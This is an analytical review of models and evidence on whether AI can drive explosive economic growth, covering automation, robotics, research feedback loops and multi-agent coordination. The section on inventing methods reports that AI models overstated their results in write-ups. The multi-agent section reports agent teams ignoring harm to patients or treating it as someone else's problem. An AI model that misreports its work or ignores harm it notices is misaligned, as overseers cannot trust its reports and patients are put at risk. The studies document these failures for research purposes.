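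### When computing can do all the essential work

Restrepo asks what happens if computing keeps growing without limit and AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science and delivering goods, has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support.

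Because bottleneck work becomes so valuable when it is scarce, firms eventually automate all of it. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because there is no pressing reason to spend computing on it. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = v(Q + H).

Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and v is the output from one unit of computing. A person who does a job that would otherwise take five units of computing frees those units for other uses, which adds 5v to output. People and computers can now each be productive without the other. Once Q is much larger than H, doubling computing almost doubles output.

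Wages in this economy stop rising with output, but they do not fall to zero. If an employer can rent the computing to do a job for $20,000 a year, nobody can earn much more than that for doing it, even if the economy becomes ten times larger. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), so it is one half when Q equals H and 1 percent when Q is 99 times H.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy without AI, because they could always keep working without it. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and it compares full automation with no automation. Thompson and colleagues doubt that people starting from today's partly automated economy would gain. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

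Jones and Tonetti find the opposite for income if people must always do some essential tasks: spending shifts to human work, and capital's share of income falls to zero. In both models, income goes to the scarce input. They differ on whether computing can eventually do the last essential tasks at a finite cost.

In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing, or one third faster if computing also does research and β is 3. Growth does not explode because he takes the growth of computing as given instead of letting extra output pay for extra chips, as in Y = BK. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model the production of computing, since the cost of automation may keep people in many jobs long after AI can technically do them. They cite an estimate, from a study of computer vision, that people would stay cheaper at many tasks for decades even if automation costs halved every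 year. The study covered systems built for particular jobs, so it probably overstates the delay for general models that many firms can share.

### The reply that physical work is different

Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work. Bara objects that movement and touch may need far more computing than reasoning, as Moravec's paradox suggests, and that some essential physical tasks may be impossible to automate. In that case, if physical work has a fixed weight of one half in production, people keep half of all income forever.

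Even so, if computing grows by 25 percent a year and human physical work by 0.5 percent, output grows by almost 13 percent. This result requires σ between physical and cognitive work to be exactly 1. If σ is below 1, as the weak-link economists believe, physical work takes up a growing share of spending, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent.

Bara also works through an example in which computing takes about 92 years to automate physical work that is very costly but not impossible to automate. The 92-year figure means little because the example treats an estimate of computing per second as a yearly total, which understates capacity about 30-million-fold, and covers the hours of only half a million workers.

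### What robots can do so far

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that the company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids in a laboratory. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the task type, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

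The gains were uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, lists success rates rising from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

DeepMind also tried the system on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and placed them in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96 percent. The company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, so outsiders cannot compare the robot's cost with a worker's. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, a set of ten would be complete about two thirds of the time.

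Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can learn to control a robot they were not designed for. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid, and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. A simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn joints and unexpected people, so success would not prove that a model could do the same work in a real home or factory.

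Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that progress in robot control has accelerated since August 2026. On five benchmarks that the company tracks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems built for robots. This weakens Bara's sharp division between cognitive and physical work.

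Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also finds that robots are still slow and fail most real-world tasks in its tests. If the recent pace continues, the company expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. A person who costs $105,000 a year can work for about 14 minutes for $12, so robots at that price would still cost more than people on any task a person can do faster than that, which includes most picking, wiping and carrying.

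### What would show that the premise has failed

Falling employment alone is weak evidence that AI workers can be multiplied like machines, because jobs also disappear when demand drops or work moves abroad. Better evidence would be an occupation in which demand jumps and firms meet it by renting more computing, without hiring anyone or raising pay. Wages in that occupation should then follow the price of computing rather than the number of people with the skill. The cost of a finished job, including failures and supervision, would have to stay below the cost of using a person even as firms bought far more computing. AI companies would also have to fund their expansion mainly from what their systems earn.

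For the economy as a whole, the most informative jobs to watch are those of the electricians, builders and technicians who put up data centres, power lines and chip factories. As long as only people can do this work, the number of AI workers will depend partly on the number of human workers. The assumption of slow labour growth will have failed across the economy when companies can build computing capacity much faster without hiring more people to build it.

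## Innovation cost: can automated research outrun harder ideas?

AI that cannot yet wire a data centre may still be able to do research, because much research happens on a computer. Extra researchers would speed up growth for a period that depends on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The assumption that innovation is costly fails if each round of discoveries adds more research capacity than the next round requires.

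### How much harder ideas have become

Both optimists and sceptics take their values of β from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It counts researchers by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A firm that spends $10 million a year on R&D when such workers earn $100,000 therefore has 100 effective researchers, whether the money goes to salaries or equipment.

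Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took 18 times as many effective researchers as at the start, so research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 13 years.

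The ratio for the whole economy could also have fallen because research spread over more and more products, as in Peretto's model, while each product remained as easy to improve as before. But research on chips, a single line of products, still became far less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found declines in crop and medical research too.

If λ is 1, β equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly improvement in the technology. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.1, because productivity grew far more slowly than chip density. To keep improvement at the same pace, research effort must rise by about 15 percent with each doubling of chip density, but nearly ninefold with each doubling of the economy's productivity.

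### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use these values to work out when automation would make growth keep accelerating. In their model, the supply of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Suppose that AI labour rises by 1 percent, and write f for the share of tasks that AI does in an activity. The extra labour then has four effects:

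- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, so software eventually becomes f_S/β_S percent more efficient.
- In hardware research, effort rises by f_H percent, so chips eventually become f_H/β_H percent better.
- In the production of goods, output rises by f_Y percent once other capital has caught up, which pays for f_Y percent more chips.
- In general research, the stock of ideas rises by f_A/β_A percent. Capital again grows along with output, which multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α), where α is the weight of capital in production.

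Each effect increases the supply of AI labour. Growth keeps accelerating if the original 1 percent comes back as more than 1 percent:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The table assumes that α is one third and that AI does the same share f of tasks in every activity listed.

| Activities in which AI does a share f of tasks | What 1 percent more AI labour brings back | Share at which growth starts to accelerate |
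|---|---|---|
| General research only | 0.48f percent | never |
| Software research only | f percent | 100% is the borderline |
| Hardware research only | 5f percent | above 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f percent | above 17% |
| All four | 7.5f percent | above 13% |

These thresholds are so low because of the hardware term, which contributes 5 of the 7.5 points in the last row. The result therefore depends heavily on a β of 0.2 for chips. That estimate is based on transistor counts, whereas AI companies care about computing per dollar. If hardware research effort grows by 6.8 percent a year but performance per dollar rises by only 8 percent a year, as it did for ordinary processors between 2008 and 2013, β for hardware would be 0.85. AI would then have to do more than 85 percent of hardware research, or 27 percent of tasks in all four activities, before growth accelerated.

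We can also infer little about timing from the fact that a threshold has been passed. If AI does 14 percent of tasks everywhere, a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of 1.05 percent. That small surplus arrives only after researchers make the discoveries and factories build the better chips.

Software research could have a faster effect, since a better algorithm runs on chips that already exist. But with a β of 1, fully automated software research would, on its own, only keep a steady pace. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but the next doubling takes twice as much research. If β were 0.8, the original 1 percent increase would lead to another of 1.25 percent, and progress would explode. If β were 1.25, it would lead to one of only 0.8 percent, and progress would slow down.

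### Research tasks that AI cannot do

The formula assumes that σ between tasks is 1, so plentiful AI labour on some tasks can always make up for scarce human labour on others. If σ is below 1, as the weak-link economists believe, automating 13 percent of tasks and then stopping gives growth only a temporary boost, because the tasks left to people soon limit it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

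The weak-link formula for goods also applies to research. If people still do a share h of the tasks, AI can raise research by a factor of at most h^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ at one half, this limit is 4 when people do half of the tasks, 16 when they do a quarter and 64 when they do an eighth. If progress in AI keeps shrinking h, the limit keeps rising, and research can accelerate as long as the limit rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Whether research can accelerate then depends more on how fast the human share shrinks than on how large it is at any one time.

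*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this reasoning to software research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing produces on those tasks. In this model, no number of weaker researchers can do a task that is beyond all of them. Simpler models add all researchers into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

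Capability and efficiency both have to improve for progress to explode. If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research less than sixfold at Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. If AI can do every task but efficiency doesn't improve, the same chips have to cover more work. Chips that do the work of three times the human staff could then at most quadruple total research.

Tadepalli estimates how many times each of the two limits doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1. Using recent data, the estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate corresponds to a β of about 0.93, close to the threshold described above. Progress explodes in 49 percent of simulations that draw the inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

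The model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. AI companies also need chips to train new models and test ideas, and Tadepalli notes that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold back progress. If a laboratory increased its number of AI researchers tenfold without buying more chips, each would have a tenth as much computing for experiments.

### Why a related model finds almost no effect by 2030

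*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result, although Anton Korinek is an author of both papers. In all three of its scenarios (the modest, substantial and extreme ones described earlier), faster discovery of ideas adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.

In the model, research spending is 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making GDP larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and so is research spending. This raises the growth of the stock of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. If research stayed that much higher permanently, the stock would eventually be about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but the first half of that gain would take roughly 14 years.

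The main difference between the two papers is that research in Korinek and colleagues' model never improves AI. They choose the path of AI's abilities in advance, and describe the gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into that choice. This leaves the software and hardware terms out of the explosion condition. Diminishing returns do not explain the gap, because Korinek and colleagues use a β of 2.86, which is the 3.1 of Bloom, Jones and colleagues converted to other units.

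The next table applies the condition to their scenarios, on the rough assumption that AI does the same share of tasks in chip and software research as in the rest of the economy.

| Scenario for 2030 | Existing tasks that AI does by itself | What 1 percent more AI labour brings back, all four terms | The same without software and hardware research | Gain in the stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
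| Modest | 2% | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.07% |
| Substantial | 9% | 0.67 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.20% |
| Extreme | 27% | 2.0 percent | 0.40 percent | 0.61% |

In the extreme scenario, the same amount of automation therefore leads to acceleration only if AI research feeds back into AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce the acceleration in the other paper, and consider their innovation effects a likely lower bound.

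Their assumption about research budgets also matters. If research effort had doubled in mid-2026 and stayed at twice its usual path, the stock of ideas would be about 5 percent higher by 2030 under their equation, or about 36 percent higher with a tenfold increase. Trammell and Korinek's estimate of 10 million virtual researchers shows that such increases are at least conceivable. However, Korinek and colleagues consider only cognitive work, and argue that physical tasks would remain a bottleneck in research. They also set σ at 0.5, so automating 27 percent of tasks and then stopping would not sustain an acceleration.

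The two results are compatible because Korinek and colleagues calculate how much a larger economy adds to research within a few years, while Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask whether growth eventually becomes self-reinforcing. The remaining disagreement is about how much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether that speedup spreads to chips and the other sciences.

### Faster progress inside one AI company

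The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, headcounts, computing use and test results for released and unreleased models. The team estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have made the models improve about 1.8 times as fast as before.

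Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 around this estimate, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and says the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure: tests may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

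Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers at both organisations had full access to that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. Staff opinion is a poor substitute, because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately, as METR (2026) noted in a review of an earlier Anthropic report. The review also criticised the company's employee survey for its small sample and coarse questions.

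Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, and calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

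A doubled pace does not by itself show that the acceleration compounds. Suppose that software efficiency triples every year and β is 1. If research effort doubled once and then followed its old trend, progress would at first be twice as fast but would lose half of the extra speed after four or five months. METR's estimate covers about a year, from October 2025, so if its measure of ability tracks software efficiency, which is uncertain, research effort must have kept growing faster than its old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far.

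Epoch AI looked at broader data, fitting several curves to four measures of AI ability, and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. Two separate straight lines predicted those three measures best. This pattern fits a single jump in speed, apparently due to the arrival of reasoning models, better than continuous acceleration.

### Inventing methods and proving theorems

AI can speed up a laboratory's work without being able to run the laboratory. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one that was new to them. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did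 better but did not fully solve the task, and the method was not new to them, so their scores are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but both studies suggest that writing code and running experiments are easier to automate than choosing a good idea and judging whether it worked. METR's finding is consistent with this division of labour. Progress at Anthropic would still speed up if people chose the direction of research and AI did much of the rest.

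In mathematics, by contrast, AI solved several famous problems in 2026. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, to which OpenAI published a solution in September. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours in total, as many as one person would work in 440 years of full-time employment.

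Such large teams are useful in mathematics partly because a proof checker can reject bad attempts at almost no cost. If each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 independent attempts have an 86 percent chance of at least one success. If an expert instead needed a week to refute each failure, checking 10,000 attempts would take about 200 years of work. This human checking is harder to skip when AI models overstate their results, as they did in Epoch AI's test.

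How much of the original thinking the agents did is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the case is stronger evidence that AI can carry out a difficult plan than that it can choose one.

A solved theorem affects economic growth mainly through what it makes possible. The explosion condition requires better software, chips or goods, and most theorems contribute to these slowly, if at all. The Navier–Stokes result is better evidence about f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, than about β.

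### Research that depends on experiments

Laboratory science has no equivalent of a proof checker. If a drug takes three years to design and seven years to test, an AI that designed it instantly would shorten the wait from ten years to seven. Companies could also test more drugs at once, but three times as many trials would need roughly three times as many patients, doctors and dollars. AI would help more by choosing better candidates. If the share of drugs that pass their trials rose from 10 to 20 percent, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments.

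*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews early evidence that AI can open up new work of this kind. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. In drug discovery, the gains from AI have been largest for moderately new drugs and for firms with enough expertise to filter out false leads. Both results suggest that AI removes one bottleneck but that specialists are still needed to deal with the next.

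Counting papers would overstate how much AI adds to innovation. One study of natural science from 1980 to 2025, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, finds that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not. Some of that difference may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The same study finds that AI use narrowed the range of topics by 4.63 percent. If researchers with the same tools pursue the same ideas, λ falls, and each extra AI researcher adds less. Halving λ in every research term of the explosion condition, with β unchanged, would raise the threshold for all four activities from 13 to 24 percent.

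Competition could also push research towards smaller steps. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms earn profits from an invention until a rival replaces it. AI makes it easier to combine distant fields, so firms at first attempt more radical inventions. Once AI does enough of the research, rivals replace each invention so quickly that firms switch to safer, incremental work. Knowledge may still grow faster, because inventions arrive more often. The model shows that the switch to incremental work is possible, but not how much automation would trigger it.

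Chip research, which has the largest effect in the explosion condition, lies between mathematics and medicine. Engineers can test a circuit design in simulation, but a new manufacturing process has to work in a factory. If AI speeds up only the design, factory work becomes the weak link, and the low threshold of 20 percent no longer applies.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful number to know would be how fast AI software becomes more efficient on a fixed set of tasks. Tadepalli finds that learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about a software explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could narrow the range by reporting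 how much computing their newest models need to match an older model's results, and how much research effort went into the improvement.

A second year of data from inside an AI company would help to show whether AI sped up research once or keeps speeding it up. If progress keeps accelerating after subtracting the effect of extra chips, the software loop is probably above its threshold. If progress settles at twice the old pace or falls back, AI has given research a large boost that will not lead to explosive growth by itself. Such a study would need tests that are still difficult for strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

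Tests like Epoch AI's would show whether AI is starting to choose good ideas as well as carry them out. The tests have to use methods people invented after the models' training data ended, so evaluators will need newer methods for each generation of models. If a model regularly matched the full human gain and reported its own failures accurately, that would be strong evidence that people's share of AI research was shrinking fast.

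For the rest of science, economists could repeat Bloom, Jones and colleagues' calculation for chips, crops and medicines, counting spending on AI computing as research effort. If research productivity stopped falling in fields that depend on factories and trials, that would cast doubt on the premise of costly innovation. A change will take longer to show up in national productivity statistics. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the growth rate of ideas rises by only about a third of a percentage point by 2030, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide.

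## Coordination cost: can AI agents work together at scale?

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem could leave the checking to a computer. In most work, somebody has to divide up the tasks, pass on results and notice when the results do not fit together. Among people, this takes a growing share of time as the group gets larger. The assumption that coordination is costly fails if AI agents avoid this growing overhead, so that a thousand of them working together produce at least a thousand times as much as one.

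### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate work so well. He answered that using a market is costly. A restaurant owner could hire a different cook every evening, but would have to find one, agree on pay and check the cooking each time. A permanent job replaces hundreds of bargains with one. Economists now call the cost of finding, bargaining with and policing a trading partner a transaction cost.

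Organising work inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows because managers make more mistakes about where people and equipment would be most useful. Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialisation. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of getting specialists to work together usually limits it sooner. For example, a large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, even though it has enough patients for each of them to specialise further.

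In a simplified version of their model, each worker in a team of n has a net output of √n − cn, where √n is the gain from specialising and cn is the output lost to coordination. If c is 0.05, net output per worker is highest in a team of 100, where each worker produces 10 units and loses 5. If c halves, the best team size rises to 400, and each worker produces 20 units and loses 10. Net output per worker doubles, but the team still loses half of what it produces because it uses the saving to specialise further. High spending on communication therefore doesn't prove that communication is expensive.

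Hierarchies limit the cost of coordination. The number of people one manager can supervise, called the span of control, determines how many layers of management a firm needs. With a span of 10, a firm with 10,000 front-line workers needs 1,111 managers in four layers. With a span of 100, it needs 101 managers in two. If each layer passes on 95 percent of the important information it receives, 81 percent reaches the top through four layers and 90 percent through two.

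### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put people and AI agents into one theory of the firm. They distinguish competence, or how well a worker does tasks, from coordination, or how well workers build on one another's output. In their example, each worker in a firm of m workers produces

competence × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m).

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The next term is what each worker gains from colleagues, and its exponent y measures the firm's average coordination. The last term shrinks because workers must spread their attention over more colleagues. If y is below 1, the loss of attention eventually outweighs the gains, and output per worker peaks at

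best size = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

With φ at 1.75 and y at 0.75, the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. Six computer programmers produce 29.8 units in one firm, compared with 21.8 if they work alone. Twelve produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in a single firm. If all workers became twice as competent, output would double, but the best firm would still have six people because competence does not appear in the formula for its size.

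The formula gives these results as coordination improves and competence stays the same:

| Coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker (1 when y is 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 2.07 |

Firms become enormous as y approaches 1, but output per worker only about doubles. Once y passes 1, output per worker keeps rising as a firm grows, so a larger firm can always undercut a smaller one. In a large enough market, a single AI firm then makes almost all the sales. If coordination keeps improving, that firm eventually shrinks, because fewer AI copies can supply everything customers want.

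Passing the threshold by a small margin would change market structure more than total output. With y at 1.1, a firm has to grow tenfold to raise output per worker by about 26 percent. Imas and colleagues expect that in practice regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity will prevent a single firm from taking over. They call their formula a little "ad hoc" and chose the values of φ and y for illustration.

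### Why a human team can beat a more capable AI

In the example, the programmers score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and the writers score the reverse. Their product needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a single weak skill pulls down sharply. Anyone working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with three programmers and three writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5 and each worker produces 13.8 units.

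Now suppose an AI scores 3 at both tasks. It beats every person in an individual test, by 3 to 1.8. But copies of one model have the same scores, so combining them does not raise their competence. A firm of six copies with the same y produces 8.3 units per copy, well below the human team.

Coordinators matter for a similar reason. They score only 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. Adding a coordinator to the six-person team raises its output from 82.7 to 91.0, even though that person would rank last on a test of individual skill.

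However, the human team's advantage is in output per worker, and firms care about cost. If an AI copy costs less than 60 percent of a worker's wage, the AI firm in this example is cheaper. The theory also assumes only one type of AI, but a firm could combine models with different strengths, as it combines programmers and writers.

Imas and colleagues describe four stages of AI, which they call regimes. They work out the results for a deep market, which can absorb any amount of output, and a small niche market. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

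| Regime | AI's skill at tasks | AI's coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best person at every task | Below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every person at every task | At most 1 | AI firms still have about seven copies. Human coordinators join AI teams and earn more than specialists |
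| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the deep market. Some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Above every person at every task | Above 1 and above every person | The giant firm remains. Specialists keep work in the niche market, but coordinators do not |

People could lose their jobs well before y reaches 1. In another version, the AI scores 4 at both tasks, a copy costs 1 unit, and nobody will work for less than 1. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point an AI firm of about 11 copies can match the human teams' output per worker, and all twelve lose their jobs. Tests of individual skill would not predict this, because the AI's scores have not changed.

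### Identical copies, shared memory and common aims

Imas and colleagues argue that human firms struggle to coordinate because people have limited attention and memory, cannot put everything they know into words, and have their own careers to look after. Copies of an AI model might avoid all three problems because they process information in the same way, can pass on a complete working file instead of a summary, and can pursue one objective. Experiments now cast some doubt on each of these advantages.

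Being identical is a handicap when a group needs independent opinions. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a group is really worth. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers, a group of N is worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between agents (ρ) is one half, 30 agents are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more agents never raises the total above two. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that debated their answers produced no more variety than one. On mathematical word problems, 30 agents were worth about 1.8 when they debated and about 6 when each revised its answers without seeing the others'. Only mixing models from different families got around the limit. Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly tested small open models, and their agents all answered the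 same question, so the result is weak evidence about groups that divide up a large job.

AI agents that share memory still need time to read it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of one chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of that model. The agents share files and a message board, and can read everything a teammate has done. On long tasks, they still spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. Some of this time may be well spent, as the Becker–Murphy model suggests. Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average, as did teams that coordinated a great deal.

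Common aims may be the weakest of the three advantages. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both targets, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. Each agent or team therefore had to choose between safety and savings.

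Software written by teams of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by a single copy. The agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole system. When they noticed that the system would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

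The gap arose partly because the team balanced two conflicting goals differently from the single agent, so it does not directly measure lost output. But both had the same goals. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. Teams matched the single agent when a coordinator wrote down the safety requirements and one agent had the authority to fix any part of the program. This remedy is much like the one human firms use, and it requires an agent that spends its time on supervision.

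### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and computing budget.

Using a team of agents helped most in financial analysis, because agents can work on separate questions. A team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent, while Fortune (2025) reports a gain of 57 percent for a team without one. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could complete more than 45 percent of the tasks, since there was less left to gain. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold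 when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

These thresholds are rough, because the statistical model behind them explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results. Comparing teams with single agents on a fixed budget shows whether a team uses computing better, but not whether it finishes sooner or whether a firm with money to spend would gain by adding more agents.

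Speed may be the main advantage of a team of agents. Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think until it had produced as much text as a whole team. The single agent achieved about four fifths of the team's gain, so most of the improvement came from extra computing rather than collaboration. But the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

Several studies in 2026 looked for the best team size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested discussion groups of one to eight agents. With one model, accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. They asked 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the fall from four agents to eight was a difference of four answers out of 51. It is clearer that larger groups have more text to process. Every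 agent in their set-up reads everything the others have written, so the amount of text grows with the square of the group's size. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried teams of up to 32 agents on web development and found an optimum near eight. They measured the amount of text the system processed per agent, not the quality or speed of the work. An agent that processes less text may be doing less work, so the result is weak evidence of how many agents a firm should use.

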